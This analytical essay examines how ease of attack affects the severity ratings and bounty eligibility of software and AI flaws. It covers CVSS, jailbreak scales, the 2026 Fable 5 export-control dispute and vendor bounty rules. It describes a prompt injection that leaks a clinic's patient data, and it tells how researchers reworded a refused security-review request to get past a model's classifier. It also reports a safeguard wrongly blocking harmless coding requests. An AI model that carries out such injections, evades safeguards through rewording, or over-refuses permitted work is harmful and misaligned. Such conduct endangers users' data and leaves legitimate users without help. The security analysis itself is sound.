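Christey, who edited the CVE catalogue, is often kinder to researchers in the message than the phrase suggests. Christey describes a 14-year-old who used ten-minute tests to find about 500 vulnerabilities in a few months, in software that sold for $100 to $500 a copy. This caused trouble for the people who ran vulnerability databases, but Christey was angry at the companies selling such insecure products, and calls the episode one of the year's biggest unreported news stories. The teenager later stopped publishing and shared findings only with a private group, which Christey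 did not think was an improvement.

Christey had less patience with reports that were wrong. In June 2006 somebody posted a batch of file inclusion claims to Bugtraq, and Christey (2006) examined six of them in *REMOTE FILE INCLUSION ( ALL )*. One repeated a flaw that another researcher had announced in March 2005. The other five did not seem to be exploitable, mostly because the code set the supposedly dangerous value itself and an attacker could not change it. Theall (2006) installed two of the products in the batch, tried the attacks, and reported in a reply under the same title that neither worked.

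The next step was automation. In September 2007 a script called arfis began downloading PHP projects, scanning them for file inclusion and posting possible flaws to a blog. Some were real, but Christey (2007), in *arfis*, was inclined to give the reports lower priority because they were unreliable. In a reply to that message, str0ke (2007), who ran the exploit archive milw0rm, reported receiving about eight of them. Two were real, and one of those had been in CVE since 2005. If each report took half an hour to check, finding the one new vulnerability would take about four hours. In the same discussion, security curmudgeon (2007), another database maintainer, wrote that disputed reports were increasingly straining the databases' resources.

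A triager in this position could reasonably become suspicious of any report that resembled the many earlier bad ones. That would disadvantage someone who had found a real file inclusion flaw, even if the triager had nothing against easy attacks. A writer at DShield, a service that collects records of attacks, found that several reported flaws did not exist, but warned readers not to conclude from the false reports that file inclusion wasn't serious.

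### When difficulty is a useful signal

Ranking discoveries by difficulty makes sense when hiring. Suppose 100 people apply for a security job and 10 of them are experts. Five of the experts have found a difficult memory flaw, and so has one of the other 90 applicants. An employer who interviews only people who have found such a flaw will meet six candidates, five of them experts. If 9 experts and 54 others have found a simple XSS flaw, only 14% of the people who found one are experts, barely better than the 10% expected from choosing at random.

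For a vendor that wants to protect its customers, ease makes a flaw more urgent, as it does in OWASP's risk scores. A study of the Chromium and Firefox bounty programs argues that a report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own staff fixed it. The study estimates how hard a flaw is to find from how often different people rediscover it. On this view, a flaw that several outsiders find in a week is worth fixing quickly, although it would do little for any one finder's reputation.

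These two uses of difficulty can coexist as long as people don't confuse them. A company can fix an easy flaw at once without offering its finder a job. But a triager who uses the finder's apparent skill to guess how much damage a flaw could do may misjudge the flaw. Mass reporting encourages this, because judging whether a report looks amateurish is much quicker than testing it.

### What carries over to AI flaws

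The history suggests that a simple AI attack can gain respect without becoming harder, provided somebody demonstrates serious harm. SQL injection was as easy in 2001 as in 1998, but by 2001 researchers had used it to break into real systems. An attack that makes a chatbot say something embarrassing may resemble an XSS pop-up, in that the demonstration looks trivial and the danger depends on what else the attacker could do with the same flaw.

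Easy tests will probably bring in many reports, good and bad. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) recorded a steep rise in valid AI vulnerability reports that year. Experts may concentrate on the most difficult and widely used targets, as they did with operating systems. A universal jailbreak for one of the models that resisted all of FAR.AI's attempts would do much more for a researcher's reputation than another jailbreak for a model that random search can break.

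The comparison is weakest for repairs. Forristal's 1998 article contained the remedy for SQL injection. Developers could check that a number was a number, treat quotation marks safely or, best of all, pass the visitor's text to the database separately as a parameter, so that the database handles it as a value and never as part of the command. For years many developers didn't do this, which is why the catalogue gained 944 SQL injection records in 2006. But anyone who received a report could find the faulty line and correct it.

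A language model has no equivalent of SQL's query parameters, since instructions and data reach it through a single channel. Training and filters can make it much better at telling the two apart, but they don't guarantee that it always will. A vendor may also find a prompt injection report harder to check, because a prompt that worked for the finder may fail on the next ten attempts, whereas an SQL injection normally works every time on the same page.

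Fixing prompt injection may make a product less useful, which gives AI vendors a reason to resist reports of it. Database and website developers did not have this reason, because a developer who was shown that a web page was open to SQL injection could change the query and close the report. A vendor shown an equally convincing demonstration of prompt injection may have to remove the assistant's permission to send email, or ask a person to approve each message.

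## How ease of attack affects severity ratings

Severity ratings, such as OWASP's risk scores, usually go up when an attack is easy, although hackers have tended to admire difficult exploits. Under these rating systems, a triager should score an easy attack at least as high as a difficult one that does the same damage. With AI flaws, people mostly argue about the damage, because many easy attacks achieve very little.

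### Attack complexity in CVSS

Version 3.1 of CVSS, the ten-point severity scale for software flaws, has a base score with two parts. Impact measures what the victim loses, and exploitability measures how easily an attacker can cause that loss.

Take the dental clinic whose email assistant sends the patient list to anyone who adds one sentence to an appointment request. The attack arrives over a network, and it needs neither an account at the clinic nor any action by the staff. It exposes confidential data but doesn't change or delete anything. CVSS gives a high loss of confidentiality the value 0.56, and the values for integrity and availability are zero. If the damage stays within the flawed system, the impact is

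$$6.42 \times [1 - (1 - 0.56)(1 - 0)(1 - 0)] \approx 3.60$$

Exploitability multiplies a constant by four values. Network access, no privileges and no user interaction are each worth 0.85. Attack complexity is worth 0.77 if it is low and 0.44 if it is high:

$$\text{Low complexity: } 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

$$\text{High complexity: } 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 2.22$$

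The CVSS base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to the next tenth. The easy attack scores 7.5, which is "high" on the CVSS scale, and the harder one scores 5.9, which is "medium". At GitHub's fixed rates, the finder would earn $3,000 more for the high rating than for the medium one.

The score also depends on what the victim has to do. If the attack works only when a receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the email, the value for user interaction falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score from 7.5 to 6.5. An attack with no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability scores zero, however easy it is.

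Attack complexity is only loosely related to skill. A rater should choose "high" when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as an unusual configuration or precise timing. A memory exploit that takes an expert three months to write but then works every time has low complexity. CVSS describes a low-complexity attack as one that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully, which poorly describes a prompt injection that works once in 200 attempts. But an amateur with a simple script can send 200 emails. Two raters could therefore reasonably score the same injection differently, one at 7.5 with low complexity and the other at 5.9 with high complexity.

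CVSS also has an optional adjustment that multiplies the base score by 0.91 if nobody has shown that an exploit works, which would reduce the clinic's score from 7.5 to 6.9. A plain-language attack will rarely get that reduction, because a report of one usually includes the working exploit.

Security teams have other complaints about CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the base score omits whether attackers are using a flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected system and whether an attacker could automate the exploit. Automation makes an attack easier, so this is partly a complaint that CVSS gives ease too little weight. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, no longer bases its deadlines for federal repairs on CVSS and now uses a decision method called SSVC.

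### Microsoft's table and 0DIN's score

Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems, grouped by what the attacker does, such as manipulating a model's answers, tampering with the model or extracting its training data. The severity of a prompt injection depends partly on the result. An injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions in that user's name, is rated "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "important", one step lower, if the victim has to click on something.

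By this rule the clinic's leak would be critical, although CVSS rates it only as high. Microsoft's table doesn't lower the rating for attacks written in plain language. It measures ease by how little the victim has to do, regardless of what the attacker knows. Other vendors have also given simple attacks top ratings, as Anthropic did with Comment and Control, an attack that planted instructions in text on GitHub.

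0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws that Mozilla launched, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

| Variable | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| BV | Blast radius | Vendors affected, divided by vendors evaluated (at most 5) |
| BM | Model blast radius | Models affected, divided by models evaluated (at most 31) |
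| RT | Retargetability | Subjects affected, divided by subjects evaluated; zero if the jailbreak can't be adapted to other subjects |
| FD | Fidelity | Average quality of the output, as a percentage divided by 100 |

0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with output that averages 80% for quality:

$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.667 + 0.3 \times 0.8) = 6.95$$

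None of the four variables measures the attacker's skill. If one person stumbled on this jailbreak in five minutes and another spent three months developing an equally effective one, both jailbreaks would score 6.95. A jailbreak with 90% fidelity that worked on only one of the 31 models, from one of the five vendors, and couldn't be retargeted to other subjects would score about 3.2.

Skill may still affect the score indirectly, because Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat a well-defended model often work on weaker ones too. But the extra points are for the attack's reach, so a beginner who found the same attack by luck would also get them.

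The formula also does not account for how dangerous the subject is. 0DIN tests jailbreaks on five tasks. Four concern illegal drugs or chemical and biological weapons, and the fifth is reproducing a passage from *Harry Potter* word for word. An average fidelity of 80% adds 2.4 points regardless of which of these tasks the jailbreak works on. The formula does not lower the score if the same information is available in any library.

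One of 0DIN's entry conditions does count ease against a finding. A jailbreak must work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because 0DIN found that these break content policies too readily. The rule disqualifies an attack that works only on these easy targets, even if the attack is ingenious. That makes sense for a program meant to pay for new knowledge, but the rule doesn't reduce the harm somebody could do with one of the excluded models.

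### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

Capability gain is how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the model's right answers from many wrong ones. Breadth is the number of different targets or attack types a technique works on, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

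Ease of weaponization measures how little effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, while cybersecurity skill falls under capability gain. A jailbreak might take one pasted sentence to use and still produce output that only a security expert could exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which introduced the four criteria, scores ease high for jailbreaks that work on the first or second try and low for those that need skilled prompting and many retries.

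Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, as does one that is almost as easy to find, while one that took months of specialist work scores zero. Hackers would award prestige in almost exactly the reverse order. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can also score zero, so a jailbreak may get a lower rating if its finder reports it responsibly than if they post it online. That would be a bad incentive if bounties followed CJS levels, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that Anthropic's program for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks is unpaid.

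Writing the four scores as $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$, the provisional level is

$$\text{CJS} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ \text{the band containing } G + B + W + D & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

Raters may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, becomes worse when combined with other findings, or can't be fixed quickly. The last reason conflicts with some bounty programs, which exclude flaws that the vendor can't fix.

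Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects it.

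Two of Anthropic's other examples are easy to use but fall at opposite ends of the severity scale. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) describes a public prompt, rated CJS-4, that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack. The other example, rated CJS-0, is a jailbreak that produces an SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials, so unlike the first, it gives the attacker nothing that a search engine wouldn't.

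The choice between 0 and 1 for gain is unusually important because the rater stops at 0, while a jailbreak rated 1 can also collect points for being broad, easy and public. Since gain is measured against existing tools, a company can also lower the severity ratings of future jailbreaks by releasing capable models. Once a public model can find a class of vulnerability, an attacker gains less from jailbreaking the next model to find it. Each jailbreak's rating may then be accurate while the general level of danger keeps rising.

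It is also unclear how to rate jailbreaks that mainly help novices. Anthropic's criterion favours output that helps experts "and not only novices". But a jailbreak that lets 10,000 beginners do what only experts could do before may cause more harm than one that saves 20 experts an afternoon. Mitchell's summary of the scale also counts a substantial reduction in the expertise that a harmful task requires. Raters would need to agree on which reading applies to rate low-skill attacks consistently.

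### Criticism and competing scales

Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation but objects that they ignore where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can say something regrettable, whereas a jailbroken agent with access to a company's production systems could shut them down. The technique would get the same CJS rating in both cases. CVSS base scores have a similar gap, and Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't do the extra work of adjusting for their own circumstances.

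It also objects to AI companies owning the scale that rates flaws in their products, and suggests that a body such as OWASP should take it over. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 and covers problems such as poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks. The writer is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is still reasonable.

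In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published another proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*. It would have the government judge jailbreaks on four criteria. Universality is the range of requests that a jailbreak works on, and depth is whether it keeps working through long conversations and extended work by an agent. "Unlocks" is the danger of the content it releases, with a low rating for capabilities that people can already get elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. A published prompt that anyone can paste rates higher on diffusion than a published technique, which still takes some work to apply.

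CNAS, like Anthropic, treats an attack as more severe if it is easy, but it gives no formula for combining the four judgments. It also describes how quickly experts can now find jailbreaks. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. That is far less than the "months of specialist work" that earn a zero for discoverability in CJS, but the testers were among the best in the world at finding jailbreaks. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of ease unless the rater also knows how skilled the testers were.

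In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Those criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's, so the idea that an easy jailbreak deserves a higher rating had moved from one company's draft to an industry proposal within about four months. The proposal is still some way from adoption, and a common scale will help only if raters at different companies give the same jailbreak similar scores.

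### The Fable 5 export controls

The draft CJS scale grew out of a dispute about a very simple jailbreak. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, the public version, used the same underlying model with much stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had deliberately set these to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin".

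Researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards within days. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and other code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they reworded the request as an ordinary programming task. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

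*Redeploying Fable 5* reports that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Such code can be nearly identical to a test script, though it sounds more alarming, because a common way to test a repair is to run the attack and check that it now fails.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

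### What each party said and wanted

The government explained only some of its reasons. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department stepped in after Anthropic failed to repair the jailbreak and shut off access straight away. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic replied that it knew only of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and that the evidence was verbal. The two sides were therefore disputing the jailbreak's severity before they had agreed on the evidence.

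Politics may also have influenced the decision. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had made tensions worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". One anonymous source is weak evidence of a motive, but if the source is right, the response depended partly on who was defending the model.

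Amazon's motives are less clear. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with the White House by phone, and that nobody had established why the company tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, which would be a reason to want the problem fixed quietly. It also develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

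Moussouris argued that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, because they had asked for legitimate defensive work and received it. Defenders need a model that can find a bug, repair it and check the repair, and she thought that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed".

Moussouris helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate earlier export controls that had accidentally covered vulnerability reporting. She also runs a company that sells help with handling vulnerabilities, and Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. Willison quotes a report in which Moussouris says Anthropic was not paying her.

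Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They argued that several other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. Most of them probably had not seen Amazon's paper, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought other models could do, but weaker evidence about this jailbreak.

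### Whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new

Anthropic then tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the special abilities that had led it to restrict Mythos 5.

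Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, because its best model was off the market. The result is still plausible, because it is consistent with the open letter and anyone with access to the same code could check it by prompting the other models.

The tests show that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but they don't rule out that the same rewording, applied to harder code, would have exposed vulnerabilities that the other models would miss. Amazon's researchers used known vulnerabilities and ones they had planted themselves. If weaker models can find all of those, the examples are too easy to show whether Fable 5 could have found more.

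A government official worried about that possibility would have had reason to investigate, however the weaker models performed on Amazon's examples. But investigating would not necessarily have required taking the model away from everyone for more than two weeks.

### The fix and its false alarms

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this in its announcement.

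The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small increase could affect many people. If developers sent ten million harmless coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly stopped an extra 0.5% of them, it would block another 50,000 legitimate requests daily. Moussouris was therefore right that blocking the technique would make the model less useful to defenders, though she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block it.

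The classifier may have added little security. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older model that could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. An attacker looking for similarly easy vulnerabilities might therefore get the same answer. The block would matter for harder code, where Fable 5, the more capable model, might have produced something Opus 4.8 could not.

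The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this as a fragile truce. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement doesn't show whether the new classifier or the tests on weaker models persuaded the government.

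A month later, Fable 5 withstood every attack in the tests that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes, so its safeguards were not weak in general. But those tests looked for universal jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers had obtained one kind of help that was close to ordinary programming, which is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

### Rating an easy attack with little capability gain

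The CJS scale did not exist when the government acted, but Amazon's finding is a good test of it. According to Anthropic's evidence, the finding provided no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0. That rating would suit Anthropic, which drafted the scale during the dispute, although its partners included Amazon.

A more cautious rater might give the finding 1 for capability gain, because Fable 5 might do better on harder code. The finding would also earn some points for breadth, since the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Rewording the request took no special skill, but the manual steps afterwards would lower the score for ease of weaponization. The finding would probably get full marks for discoverability, because any programmer might make the same request by accident. The total could put it well above CJS-0. Moussouris's claim that nobody could fix the behaviour would then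 be a reason to raise the level further, although she meant it as a reason to leave the model alone.

Ease matters a great deal once there is some gain for it to spread. A rough way to think about it is

$$\text{added harm} = \text{number of attackers} \times \text{extra harm each can do}$$

Suppose a difficult jailbreak lets three experts each do an extra $100,000 of damage, for a total of $300,000. An easy one lets 10,000 people each do an extra $50, for a total of $500,000. The easy jailbreak is worse, even though each person does little extra damage. But if those 10,000 people could already do the same damage with a free tool, the easy jailbreak adds no harm.

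A rater who knows only that an attack is easy knows something about its exploitability but not how much harm it could do. A triager can therefore be wrong to dismiss a finding because it is simple, and a government can be wrong to treat a simple bypass as an emergency.

The ease of an attack also provides some information about the safeguard. If one ordinary rewording gets past a classifier, others might as well, and some may produce more harmful output. That is a good reason to test further before choosing a rating. In the Fable 5 case, testers could have used the same rewording on code with vulnerabilities that usually only leading experts can find, then given that code to the weaker models. If Fable 5 had found vulnerabilities that the others missed, the simple request would have deserved a high rating.

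## Which AI flaws bounty programs accept

A triager rates a flaw's severity only if the program accepts that type of flaw. Many programs publish lists of AI flaws they won't consider, and these lists usually include jailbreaks. Vendors most often explain the exclusion by saying that a report shows no harm or that the model is behaving as expected. They don't say that jailbreaks are too easy.

### What vendors' policies cover

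Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, such as model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They searched for each company's reporting rules on bounty platforms, on the web and in security.txt files, which websites use to tell researchers how to report flaws. They found nothing for 96 companies (36%) and at least a contact address for the other 168.

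Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check that the labels were consistent, two of them labelled the same 100 passages independently and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

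Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the two agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. They scored 0.816. If chance agreement was 20%, they agreed on about 85% of the passages, which is good for this kind of work.

They also counted how often the policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the 18 types:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
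| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Model extraction means copying a company's model, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

In this table, the results for hallucinations, jailbreaks and model extraction are consistent with a bias against easy attacks, but those for prompt injection are not. A hallucination requires no attack, a jailbreak may take a few sentences, and extracting a model usually takes expertise. Prompt injection can also take a single sentence, yet most of the policies that mention it accept it. An obvious difference is that a prompt injection can hurt somebody other than the person typing, while a jailbreak usually affects only the attacker's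 own conversation.

Vendors were also much more accepting of flaws they defined by result, meaning what goes wrong with the system, such as one customer seeing another's data. Piao and colleagues found 32 mentions of such flaws, and 29 were in scope. A vendor's promise to consider any unauthorised access to data applies even if the attacker got in with one plain sentence.

The counts are small, and they describe vendors' written rules rather than their decisions. Another 115 vendors accept reports but haven't updated their policies to cover AI flaws. One of them, the coding tool maker Cursor, has still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs.

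### The reasons vendors give

Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors excluded AI flaws. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrated impact; Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five excluded results they could not reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Ease of attack is not among the reasons they recorded.

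This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Nine vendors listed exclusions without explaining them, and a company has little to gain from telling researchers that it looks down on simple work.

Some of the stated reasons would also be poor pretexts for rejecting attacks because they are easy. A reproducibility rule mostly excludes attacks that need luck or careful adjustment, because those fail when a triager tries them. Ease normally raises a risk score, so an easy attack can be low-risk only if it does little damage. A flaw that nobody can patch may be easy or hard to exploit.

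Rejections for "no impact" or "expected behaviour" are more open to prejudice. A triager who considers one-sentence attacks trivial may not check what else the sentence could make the assistant do, and may then honestly write "no impact". The triager's low opinion of easy attacks would then have caused the rejection, but the record wouldn't show it.

### How to detect a judgment of triviality

Rejection rates alone don't show whether a bounty program is biased against easy attacks, because easy reports may be less likely to show real harm. Suppose a program receives 100 easy reports and 100 difficult ones. Regardless of difficulty, it accepts 80% of the reports that show real harm and 5% of the rest. If 20 of the easy reports and 60 of the difficult ones show real harm, the program will accept 20 easy reports and 50 difficult ones.

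To test whether the ease of finding a flaw affects how triagers judge its harm, an experimenter could give two groups the same report and demonstration, but tell one group that the finder spent five minutes on it and the other that it took three months. If the five-minute group wrote "no impact" more often, ease would be affecting their judgment.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI flaws until October 2025, accept an attack that reveals an application's standing instructions only if those instructions contain sensitive information. They accept the recovery of a model's training data only if it leaks something that isn't public. The attack could require the same skill whether or not the text is sensitive, so in both rules Google was judging what the attacker obtained.

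Google also excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already allow, such as getting an answer that is available online. A jailbreak that took months to develop would be excluded if it only produced the text of a public web page.

"Expected behaviour" is easier to check because the vendor's own conduct provides evidence. The label is credible if the vendor's documentation described the behaviour before the report arrived. It is less credible if the vendor rejects the report and then changes the product to stop the behaviour, although the vendor may have rejected it in haste or to save money, not out of contempt for an easy attack. However, some vendors can resolve a flaw by documenting it. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* exclude vulnerabilities that the company addresses only by updating its documentation.

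### Rules at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

Four of the largest AI vendors now have similar bounty rules. They will consider reports of attacks on other users, but their main programs exclude jailbreaks in the finder's own chat.

| Program | Injection that harms another user | Jailbreak in the finder's own chat | Other route for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI program | Accepted | Excluded | Feedback button in the product |
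| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Excluded | Occasional private programs |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Anthropic has rated one critical | Excluded | Email address and separate jailbreak programs |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | Accepted if severe enough | Excluded | "AI derived harm" option on the reporting site |

Google's exclusion of jailbreaks predates the AI Vulnerability Reward Program it launched in October 2025, though the two are often associated. The criteria in Google (2023) already put jailbreaks "in your own session" out of scope. The 2025 program moved AI flaws from Google's abuse program into one set of rules. According to SecurityWeek, it pays for attacks that change a victim's account or steal sensitive data.

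In the launch announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) give a reason for the exclusion. They ask people to report harmful content through the feedback button inside each product because it records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a sensible way to collect training material, but people who report harmful content this way don't earn a bounty.

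In October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through a different program, which covers open-source software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. The problem was with reports produced using AI rather than reports about flaws in AI.

OpenAI has changed its position the most. Its original security bounty, launched in 2023, treated problems with what a model says as "strictly out of scope" (quoted by Piao and colleagues). OpenAI argued that these were not separate bugs it could fix directly, and that solving them usually took substantial research. People could still report them through another channel, without payment.

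On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which text from a third party takes control of a user's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. The program still excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives as examples those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI runs private programs for some dangerous subjects, such as biological threats, and may consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

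In ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI says it wants to pay for bug fixes and cannot reward requests for "general product improvements". OpenAI therefore still objects to paying for flaws it can't fix one at a time, but it no longer counts every prompt injection among them.

The requirement that an injection work at least 50% of the time excludes some dangerous attacks. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries it on 20 people has an 88% chance of at least one success. The rule would exclude this attack but accept a simple one that works nearly every time.

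Anthropic's security bounty covers its infrastructure and code, and the company asks people to report jailbreaks by email. Since August 2024, it has also run bounty programs specifically for jailbreaks. For the first, it invited researchers to attack an unreleased safety system with "novel, universal" jailbreaks. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), a model producing credit card information once, in a way nobody could repeat, would not qualify.

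Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes another invitation-only program. The program ended in May 2025, and its participants moved to a new one that tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne. Anthropic does not accept tricks that reveal Claude's system prompts, because it publishes those itself.

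Of the four vendors, Anthropic comes closest to excluding trivial findings, because its 2024 program asked for "novel" jailbreaks. A well-known jailbreak would not have qualified, however much harm it could do. But a beginner who stumbled on a new universal jailbreak would have met the requirement, since novelty doesn't depend on difficulty. "Universal" refers to how much an attack unlocks, although finding such an attack on a well-defended model usually takes skill.

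Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* has the most detailed exclusions. It rejects prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to reveal the assistant's standing instructions, and cases in which the model only appears to run code. It also excludes attacks that require "extensive or unlikely user actions", a rule that works against complicated attacks.

Another rule excludes categories of flaw for which Microsoft is already working on a broad solution. Microsoft could use this rule to reject a new prompt injection of a familiar kind, and the finder might well conclude that the company thought it too simple. Microsoft could also reject an equally familiar memory flaw under the same rule.

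Microsoft says its triagers also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit when they rate its severity. If they follow normal security practice, they give easier attacks a higher rating. That could make a flaw eligible for a bounty, since the Copilot program does not pay for low-severity flaws.

TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* describes a dispute over these rules. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, and Microsoft replied that they did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities. One involved prompt injections that exposed the assistant's standing instructions. The bounty rules explicitly exclude this kind of exposure, so Microsoft could have rejected that report without considering how easy the attack was. The rule is still open to question, because knowing an assistant's instructions may help someone plan a more harmful attack.

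In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended its bounties to all of its online services by default, including new ones as soon as they are released. But its general terms, which it last updated on 20 November 2026, still exclude harmful content.

0DIN buys jailbreaks of other companies' models, so someone whose jailbreak is out of scope everywhere else can try selling it there. This is evidence that a jailbreak can be worth money even if vendors exclude it from their bounties. 0DIN has exclusions too, and does not pay, for example, for jailbreaks of Amazon's Nova that produce copyrighted text or information about illegal drugs.

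### Thacker's argument about the root cause

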